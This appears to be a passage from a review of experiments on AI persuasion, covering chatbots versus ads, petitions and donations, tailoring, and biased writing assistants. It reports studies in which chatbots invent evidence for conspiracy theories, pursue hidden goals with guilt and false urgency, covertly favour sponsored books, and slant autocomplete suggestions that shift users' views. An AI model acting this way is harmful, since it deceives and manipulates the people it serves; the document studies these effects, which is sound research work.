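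In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 percentage points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement. The second comparison is less reliable because the minimum-wage video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues took the advertisement's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

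Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 the least, but even Grok 4 was more persuasive than the advertisements. The same team's 2025 study, cited above for its cost estimates, had found no clear difference between an older Claude model and campaign advertisements. Newer models may account for the change. But the experiment tested only one advertisement per issue, and the chatbots had much more time. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than a short video, but not that it persuades more per minute of a voter's attention.

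The size of the video's effect is a reason for caution about all these numbers. In the survey, this single advertisement shifted support for a policy by more than 13 percentage points, whereas Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts people's choice of candidate by less than one. People change their minds more easily about policies than about candidates, but part of the difference probably arises because participants were paid to watch the video and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. The chatbots' measured effects are probably inflated for the same reason.

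The results also complicate the explanation that chatbots persuade by citing facts. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt as the *Science* experiments and found no overall benefit. On immigration, the chatbots' effect was 19.6 percentage points with that prompt and 21.0 with a plain instruction to persuade. The information prompt slightly helped three of the four models but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. The prompt may add little because current models already cite many facts without being told to. Facts still seem important, since the Canadian and Polish chatbots were much less persuasive without them, but telling a chatbot to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive.

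### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to a real decision than moving a slider on an opinion scale, which requires no commitment. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, chatbots tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Those who stopped partway did not count as having signed.

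In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who had talked to an AI about something non-political. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. They also gave the organisation slightly more money. People could raise further donations by clicking a button up to 100 times, but the effect on this task was weaker and disappeared when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

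People's opinions of the petitions changed much less, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. The instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The information prompt was among the best of the eight for changing opinions but the worst for signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best prompt for signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the chatbot choose among several techniques, such as asking for a small commitment first or helping people plan when they would act.

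Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a chatbot's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, and they warn that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The first experiment found a correlation of 0.05 but compared only 15 versions of the chatbot, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

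Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who did. The election experiments show a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues found that American chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among the opposing candidate's supporters, and raised the stated likelihood of voting only among supporters of the candidate they argued for. A campaign could therefore benefit from a chatbot that changes nobody's mind, if it gets enough sympathisers to vote, sign or donate.

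The fourth experiment in the contest with human experts measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each participant talked to an AI, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI that discussed something non-political. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while the AI instructed to explain what a donation would achieve increased it by about 21 pence.

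The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of about 15 pence is more certain. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

### Tailoring arguments to the individual

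Many fears about AI persuasion concern tailoring, or microtargeting, in which a persuader chooses arguments to suit each person. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, warned that language models could become part of a "manipulation machine" that targets people's individual vulnerabilities without human help. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, pointed out that tailoring used to be laborious, because campaigns had to profile people and write a separate message for each type of person, and that the messages were one-way. Language models could do this work and also reply to what each person says.

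Tailoring can help only if different arguments work on different people. If hospital waiting times are the best argument for nearly everyone, a chatbot gains little from knowing that one user is 60 and votes Conservative. The experiments suggest that largely the same arguments work on everyone. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The study had enough participants for the researchers to be confident that the benefit was real, but it was about a fifth of what the information prompt added.

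Smaller experiments have had similar results. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant loss of persuasiveness when they removed personalisation, although their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss.

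Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for messages that drew people into an exchange. This conflicts with the *Science* study, in which conversation added roughly 3 points. The *Science* result is probably more reliable, because that study was much larger and so better able to detect a difference of that size.

The evidence therefore does not support the idea that a chatbot persuades mainly by using a secret profile of the user. But the profiles in these experiments contained only a few demographic facts and a short statement of opinion. None of the studies tested an assistant that has handled someone's messages for two years and so has far more information about them. The chatbots without profiles could also adapt to what people told them during the conversation, so the experiments measured only the added benefit of having information about a person in advance.

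### What paid, assigned conversations cannot show

The participants were paid volunteers. A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* observed that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments, and that distraction, cynicism or reluctance could reduce the effect in a real campaign. Weighting the sample to match the British population by age, sex and education hardly changed the results of the *Science* study, but it cannot correct for the absence of people who would never sign up for such a conversation.

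Participants may also have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. In the election experiments, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have made them more wary or shown them which answer would please the researchers. A wish to please is unlikely to explain all the results. It would not last for months, as part of the AI's effect did in the contest with experts, and it would not make people concede more to an AI than to a human debater when nobody had told them which one they were talking to.

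Almost everyone in these studies heard one side of an argument, on one occasion or a few, whereas regular users of a chatbot may talk to it every day. Repetition could strengthen the effect or keep it from fading, but people might also tire of a chatbot that keeps returning to the same cause and stop listening. This uncertainty is important because the effect declined sharply over five to ten months, and it would matter much more if something renewed it every week. The actions that researchers measured were also small. Persuading people to sign a petition or give away part of a £1 bonus does not show that a chatbot could change how they vote or whether they vaccinate a child.

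In all of these experiments, researchers chose the position and told the chatbot to argue for it. The results therefore indicate what a company, campaign or government could gain by giving the same instruction, but not how often anyone gives it.

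## Experiments with false, hidden or manipulative persuasion

Chatbots seem to persuade largely by supplying facts, so they may be more persuasive when arguing for true positions, which usually have more and better evidence behind them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is consistent with this. It showed that talking to a chatbot could lastingly weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a chatbot that is free to invent evidence can produce as much as it needs for a false position, and people can rarely check a claim in the middle of a conversation.

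### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with 3,996 American adults, that tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Starting with unsure people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

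In the first study, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, and its instructions allowed it to make up evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The second study used the standard GPT-4o, and its safeguards made almost no difference. It attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, and it raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. In both studies, the difference in size between the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

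Accurate arguments did produce more large changes in belief. In the first study, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while the accurate one persuaded a smaller number to drop a theory almost entirely.

In the first two studies, participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the chatbot that argued against the theory. However, Costello and colleagues report that ratings across all four studies combined slightly favoured the chatbot that argued against it, so the misleading one may not be better liked in general.

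The false beliefs were easy to reverse. After the first study's misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied, and a second chatbot went through its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, one person was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That person's belief rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction. But the conditions were ideal, because the correction came within minutes from a chatbot that had the whole transcript, and nobody defended the original claims. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get no correction.

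### Telling the chatbot to be truthful

In the third study, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory still lowered belief in it, by 11.0 points, but arguing for it now raised belief by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because the chatbot failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in that 15% of conversations.

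When the truthful chatbot did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It could still mislead by choosing and arranging true statements, a practice known as paltering. For example, a chatbot can truthfully say that aircraft leave trails and that governments have experimented with changing the weather, and leave the reader to connect the two. The standard model was free to lie, but its persuasion did not depend on lying. In its most accurate quarter of conversations, where a fact-checker would find few false claims, belief in the theory still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average.

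The size of the drop from the second study to the third is less certain than it looks, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the later group was about eleven years younger on average. The gap within the third study, 11.0 points versus 4.6, is between randomly assigned groups.

The fourth study compared four leading models of the time, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the theory.

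| Model | Change in belief (points) | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, truthful instructions | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against it in most of the others and declined in the rest, so people believed the theory less after talking to it. OpenAI had evidently built a model that resisted this kind of instruction, and the other three companies had not. More false claims did not make a model more persuasive. Claude's claims were false about half as often as Grok's or Gemini's, yet it raised belief at least as much.

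### What people would post

Before and after the conversation, participants in the fourth study also wrote a pretend social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to publish it. Truth had a clear advantage on this measure. After hearing the case against the theory, the share of people who would publish a supporting post fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing one rose by 22.2. The case for the theory raised the share who would publish a supporting post by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but each of these increases could be due to chance.

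Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publish than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Even participants whose belief had not fallen became less willing to post in favour of the theory. False beliefs that people get from a chatbot may therefore spread less than corrections do. This may limit the harm to public debate, but people also act on beliefs they never post about, for instance when they vote or decide whether to vaccinate a child.

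People who trusted AI changed their views more in both directions, while those who used it often changed theirs less. Politics, age and religiosity did not reliably predict how much the chatbots could change a person's views. The smaller effect on frequent users suggests that experience with AI may make people somewhat more cautious, although these users may differ from other people in ways the researchers did not measure.

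### Why persuasive chatbots become less accurate

In most conversations in their 2025 *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell the chatbots to lie. They had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The model rated 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

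The more persuasive settings reduced accuracy by different amounts. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. Its overall share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. The Llama models' accuracy fell by about 2 points when they used the draft replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. An average conversation had about one inaccurate claim.

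The inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded no better. This test is weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the conspiracy experiments support the same conclusion, since Claude persuaded people at least as well as models that lied twice as often. A likely explanation is that a chatbot that has to produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones. If so, a company or campaign that trains a chatbot only to persuade could misinform people without meaning to.

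When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasion did not change, so the trade-off between the two is not inevitable.

### Manipulative tactics

A chatbot can also manipulate people without saying anything false, for example by making them feel guilty or rushed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two fictitious investment funds, or chose between two fictitious food supplements.

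About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided information. The others talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour the riskier fund. The researchers told the chatbot to use manipulative tactics on half of this group. For the other half, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Comparing the two halves shows how much the tactics add to the effect of a hidden goal.

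In the policy conversations, another language model checked the chatbots' replies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the replies from the chatbot with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of the other chatbot's. Both chatbots changed people's opinions and their willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but the manipulative one did no better than the other. People were less likely to be persuaded if their chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it disparaged an opposing group. These are correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

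The tactics sometimes helped. With manipulative instructions, the chatbot got more people to switch their preferred supplement and more people to strengthen an existing preference for a fund. Akbulut and colleagues did not count the tactics used in those conversations, so nobody can say which ones were responsible.

Effects varied widely by subject. Compared with the cards, the chatbots did best on investment and worst on health, where the chatbot without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive, possibly because of Gemini's built-in safeguards. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were made to look like reviews from ordinary users. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests its model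 for manipulation on one subject in one country therefore learns little about the model's effects on other subjects or in other countries.

### A chatbot with something to sell

The strongest evidence for hidden persuasion comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing steered them toward one. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

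| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

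The last column is an average score. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly enthusiastic chatbot reported any bias, but they were usually right about which books it had favoured. Hiding the promotion made it harder to notice but less effective, because the chatbot had to promote the books less strongly.

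The chatbot praised sponsored books, but making the other books sound worse was more closely linked to success. It added caveats to rival books or described them flatly, and gave sponsored books about 67 more words each. It rarely made things up. A shopper who saw only the final recommendation would have had little reason to be suspicious, because the bias lay mostly in what the chatbot left out about the other books.

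Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels do not significantly reduce persuasion. They measured a reduction of 5.7 percentage points, but given the size of the groups, the true effect could plausibly range from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase. Labels may therefore help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created real conviction. Most people in every group chose the dollar over a book with an average price of $7.40, so the chatbot was influencing a choice that few of them cared much about. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive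 chatbot.

### Why it may help that someone is already deciding

Hidden persuasion does not always work this well. In an eight-week trial during everyday use, a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy barely changed them. One likely reason is that the book buyers were already making the decision the chatbot was meant to influence. They had asked for advice, so they read what it wrote. Few probably had firm opinions about books they had never heard of, and the chatbot chose which alternatives they saw. They also decided immediately, so the effect did not have to last and no rival seller could reply.

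A small push can also decide a close choice. Suppose a reader would rate one novel 70 out of 100 and another 69. If a chatbot raises the second rating by 2 points, the reader will buy the second novel instead, though their opinion has barely changed. The same 2 points wouldn't change the vote of someone who rates one candidate 80 and the other 20. The jump from 22% to 61% therefore can't be compared with a shift in points on an attitude scale.

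This explanation is an inference, because no experiment has randomly varied whether people were already making a decision. Google DeepMind's results fit it only partly. The chatbots did well when people were dividing money between two funds but poorly when they were choosing between two supplements, though that decision was just as immediate. If the explanation is right, a chatbot with a hidden preference would have the most influence over undecided voters who ask it to compare candidates shortly before voting, especially in local races where they know little about the candidates.

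## Experiments in which AI suggests, rewrites or corrects people's words

### Autocomplete with an opinion

A writing assistant affects what people write as well as what they read. Older psychological research had shown that getting people to write in favour of a position can move them towards it. An assistant that keeps suggesting one side's arguments might therefore change users' opinions without openly arguing with them.

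*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had set up to suggest text that either praised or criticised social media. People with an assistant were twice as likely as those without one to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

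One possible explanation is that they had simply learned new arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University tested this with Jakesch and others in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes in detail the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

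In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring standardised tests, and could insert them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. Afterwards everyone answered a question about testing, hidden among unrelated survey questions.

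On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point more favourable to testing than people who had written alone. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a span of four points, so this is roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Chatbots moved people by a similar amount, 9.4 points, in the *Science* experiments on open argument, although the questions were too different for a close comparison. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so new information cannot be the whole explanation.

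About 30% of the people given the assistant never inserted a suggestion, and their attitudes shifted too. They chose not to insert any, so comparing them with the control group is not a randomised test. But this selection would probably make an effect harder to detect, since opponents of standardised testing had the most reason to refuse suggestions in its favour.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions shifted from their earlier position towards the view the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not shift.

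Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. People may find it easier to resist an open argument than a suggested ending to their own sentence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT's arguments were less persuasive when people were told it was biased towards the other party.

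The researchers measured the shift only in the short term, so nobody knows how long it lasts. They also built in the bias deliberately, whereas the makers of most commercial autocomplete systems say they avoid overt political content. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "bias explicitly built into AI interactions is a very plausible scenario". If a company built in such bias, its users would probably not notice.

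### From remembering to judging

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may read their own essay as evidence of what they think. Or the suggested arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they give their opinion in the survey. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

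In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what people think while writing with an AI assistant. They had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. Immediately afterwards, each person watched a replay of the session while an interviewer paused it at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

Writers normally begin by searching their memory. One participant had started by recalling friends made during the pandemic, and another had recalled friends his wife lost over politics. The assistant interrupted this search by offering a sentence whenever the writer paused for a second or two, which is also when people work out what to say next. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and began typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

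When a suggestion appeared, participants asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than coming up with a sentence. But people agree with many things they would never have chosen to say. One participant had meant to write mostly about the good side of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Several assumed the assistant knew the subject because it wrote fluently. Participants still felt in control because they could delete anything they disliked, and some rejected suggestions that didn't match their experience or sounded too one-sided.

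Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the Jakesch experiment, which they sorted into 20 topics such as mental health. If the assistant had suggested something on a topic, the topic was much more likely to appear in the essay, even in sentences people had typed themselves. People may have taken ideas from the suggestions and put them in their own words, which could explain why those who never pressed the tab key also changed their minds. But part of the correlation probably arose because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so someone who was writing about mental health would have seen more suggestions about it.

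### How readers see people who use AI

Autocomplete supplies a phrase at a time, but many people now ask AI to write the whole text and put their own name to it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied how this changes what readers think of the writer. Across five studies, they recruited 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers who rated the writers' paragraphs, plus 8,798 readers for two tests of trust and persuasion.

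In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and explained their opinion in a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph. Participants had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then say which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

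Writers chose the AI version 63% of the time and their own 16% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. They edited the AI version in only 23% of cases, usually by changing a few words. Convenience cannot explain the choice, because they had already written their own paragraph. When they preferred the AI version, about half the time they said it expressed their opinion better than they had.

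A separate group of 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The researchers left out cases where writers had preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI version. The table shows how ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs differed from ratings of the same writers' own paragraphs.

| What readers rated, from 0 to 100 | Change with AI (points) |
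|---|---|
| How informative the paragraph was | +23.4 |
| How optimistic the writer seemed | +9.6 |
| How clear the paragraph was | +9.5 |
| How confident the writer seemed | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion seemed | +4.5 |
| How friendly the writer seemed | +4.5 |
| How open the writer seemed to other views | −0.8 |
| How angry the writer seemed | −3.7 |

These results only partly support the fear that AI will make people's complaints milder. The writers sounded less angry and more cheerful, but their opinions seemed stronger.

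Writers also seemed to come from a more privileged background. The odds that a reader would place them at a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI. If half of readers would place a writer above a given level after reading the writer's own paragraph, about 84% would do so after reading the AI version. The odds rose almost as much for seeming to have a higher income and for seeming to be a native English speaker.

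Röttger and colleagues put the same questions to readers and to the writers themselves. Readers' impressions matched the writers' own answers less well when AI had helped with the writing. This suggests that AI was not just revealing real views and confidence that clumsy prose had hidden, so "distortion" is a fair word for its overall effect.

AI also made the writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 dimensions, mostly by changing how readers saw the people at the lower end. Writers whose own paragraph had made them seem unusually hesitant gained about 18 points in confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. Many people would welcome this kind of homogenisation for themselves, particularly if they struggle with writing, but it makes it harder for readers to tell who is sure of an opinion and who is only leaning towards it.

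The average distortion was similar for all three models, at 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT, and no two models had clearly opposite effects on any dimension. The distortion varied more with how much people wrote themselves. It averaged 10.5 points when the model received only a number, 6.0 when it had to "improve" a finished paragraph, and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one.

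### Why warnings and instructions did little

Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate how acceptable various changes to their writing would be, from 0 to 100. Making it clearer scored 81 on average. Making their political views seem more extreme scored only 35, although the writers had approved paragraphs that did this.

The writers may not have known that the AI was distorting their opinions. In a second study, the researchers showed some of 669 new writers a notice that they had to acknowledge twice. One version included the warning that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". No version had a reliable effect on how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Many writers may therefore accept some distortion in exchange for a clearer text. However, a general warning doesn't show people how their own paragraph has changed. It might work better to tell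 them, for example, that readers would place them at 80 on the scale instead of the 70 they had in mind.

In the third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the AI's output. They used only bullet points as input, because AI had exaggerated opinions most in that condition. They first added a 113-word instruction that described the problem and told the model not to distort the writer's position. Writers still seemed 6.2 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs, compared with 7.4 points without the instruction, and the difference between these two figures could be due to chance.

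Like the persuasion training in the *Science* experiments, the other method chose among several drafts, but it selected for faithfulness to the writer. One reward model, trained on readers' ratings, predicted how extreme readers would find each draft. Another used only the bullet points to predict how extreme they would find the paragraph the writer would have written unaided. The software picked the draft whose predicted rating was closest to the one predicted for the writer's paragraph. If the predictions were 70 for the writer's paragraph and 73, 80 and 88 for the drafts, the software would choose the draft rated 73.

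This cut the exaggeration by more than half, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. The milder drafts also gave writers a smaller boost in apparent confidence, clarity and knowledge, because readers tend to associate these qualities with extreme opinions. Röttger and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to fix the problem. That may be too pessimistic, since writers still preferred the corrected version in about half of cases and the method's predictions were fairly rough. Still, a company that made the correction would have a slightly less popular product, and its users would barely notice the benefit.

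Two final studies measured the effects on readers. In one, 802 people received 20p per round and decided how much to give to the author of a paragraph, knowing that the author would get triple that amount and could return some of it. They gave 1.6p more to the author when AI had written the paragraph. In the other, with 7,996 people, the AI paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones.

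AI writing's advantages in trust and persuasiveness came almost entirely from cases where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that distortion makes AI writing more trusted and persuasive. But they measured distortion as the gap between two paragraphs by the same person, and they had already found that the gap is largest when the person's own paragraph is weak. AI may have done better in those cases only because the paragraph it was compared with was weak.

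### Edits that change the meaning

Readers' impressions can change even when a text makes the same claims. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI also changes the claims. They used 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The essays were about self-driving cars, and each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar. They could then compare the models' changes with the students' own.

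The researchers compared the versions using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, like coordinates on a map, so that texts with similar content are close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions, while the AI revisions moved them much further and nearly all in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay had been. The shift was largest when the models had to expand or complete an essay, but it was still considerable when they were told to fix only the grammar.

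Distance on such a map partly reflects vocabulary and style, so it does not prove that an essay argues something new. The examples are better evidence that edits changed what essays argued. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which is nearly the reverse. It also dropped "perhaps" and said America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. Such examples show that grammar edits can change an argument, but they do not show how often this happens.

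The models also made the essays less personal. Even when told to make minimal edits, they cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed these counts by less than 5%. They also replaced arguments from personal experience with statistics and logic. A student who argues from a grandmother's need for a lift to the hospital may get back a paragraph on mobility for the elderly that makes the same point without the personal detail.

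Abdulhai and colleagues also examined 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose papers that had one review by a person and one that detection software attributed entirely to AI, so the AI reviews did not cover better papers. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The difference is given as a full point in the abstract, which does not match these averages.) The AI reviews focused less on whether a paper was clear or relevant and more on whether others could reproduce its results. Reviewers who break the conference's ban on AI-generated reviews may also be more hurried or lenient than their colleagues, so AI may not account for the whole difference. If AI does account for much of it, a scientific field's standards are changing without anyone having decided to change them.

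### More extreme or more neutral?

Another part of Abdulhai and colleagues' work seems to contradict the British results. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which they could use as they liked. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote alone. For example, if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

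AI made British writers seem more extreme and American writers more neutral. The most important difference between the studies is probably whether the model was given the writer's position. Röttger and colleagues always provided it, as a number, a list of reasons or a finished paragraph, and the model then made a strong case for that position. The American writers could paste in the question alone. A chatbot asked only "Does money lead to happiness?" will often set out both sides, and a user in a hurry may submit that answer.

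The American result is also much weaker evidence. The researchers randomly decided who could use the model, but not who would use it heavily. Of the 55 people with access, 28 generated little or none of their essay with it, and their essays resembled those of people who wrote alone. The 68.9% figure compares only the other 27 with the control group. People without a firm opinion on money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a chatbot write the essay, in which case many of those essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing all 55 with the 45 people in the control group would have avoided this problem but diluted the effect of heavy use.

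The topics differed too. "It depends" is a more natural answer to a question about money and happiness than to a proposal for compulsory vaccination. Even within the American research, AI did not always push towards neutrality. When the models revised the essays on self-driving cars, they tended to make them more favourable to the technology.

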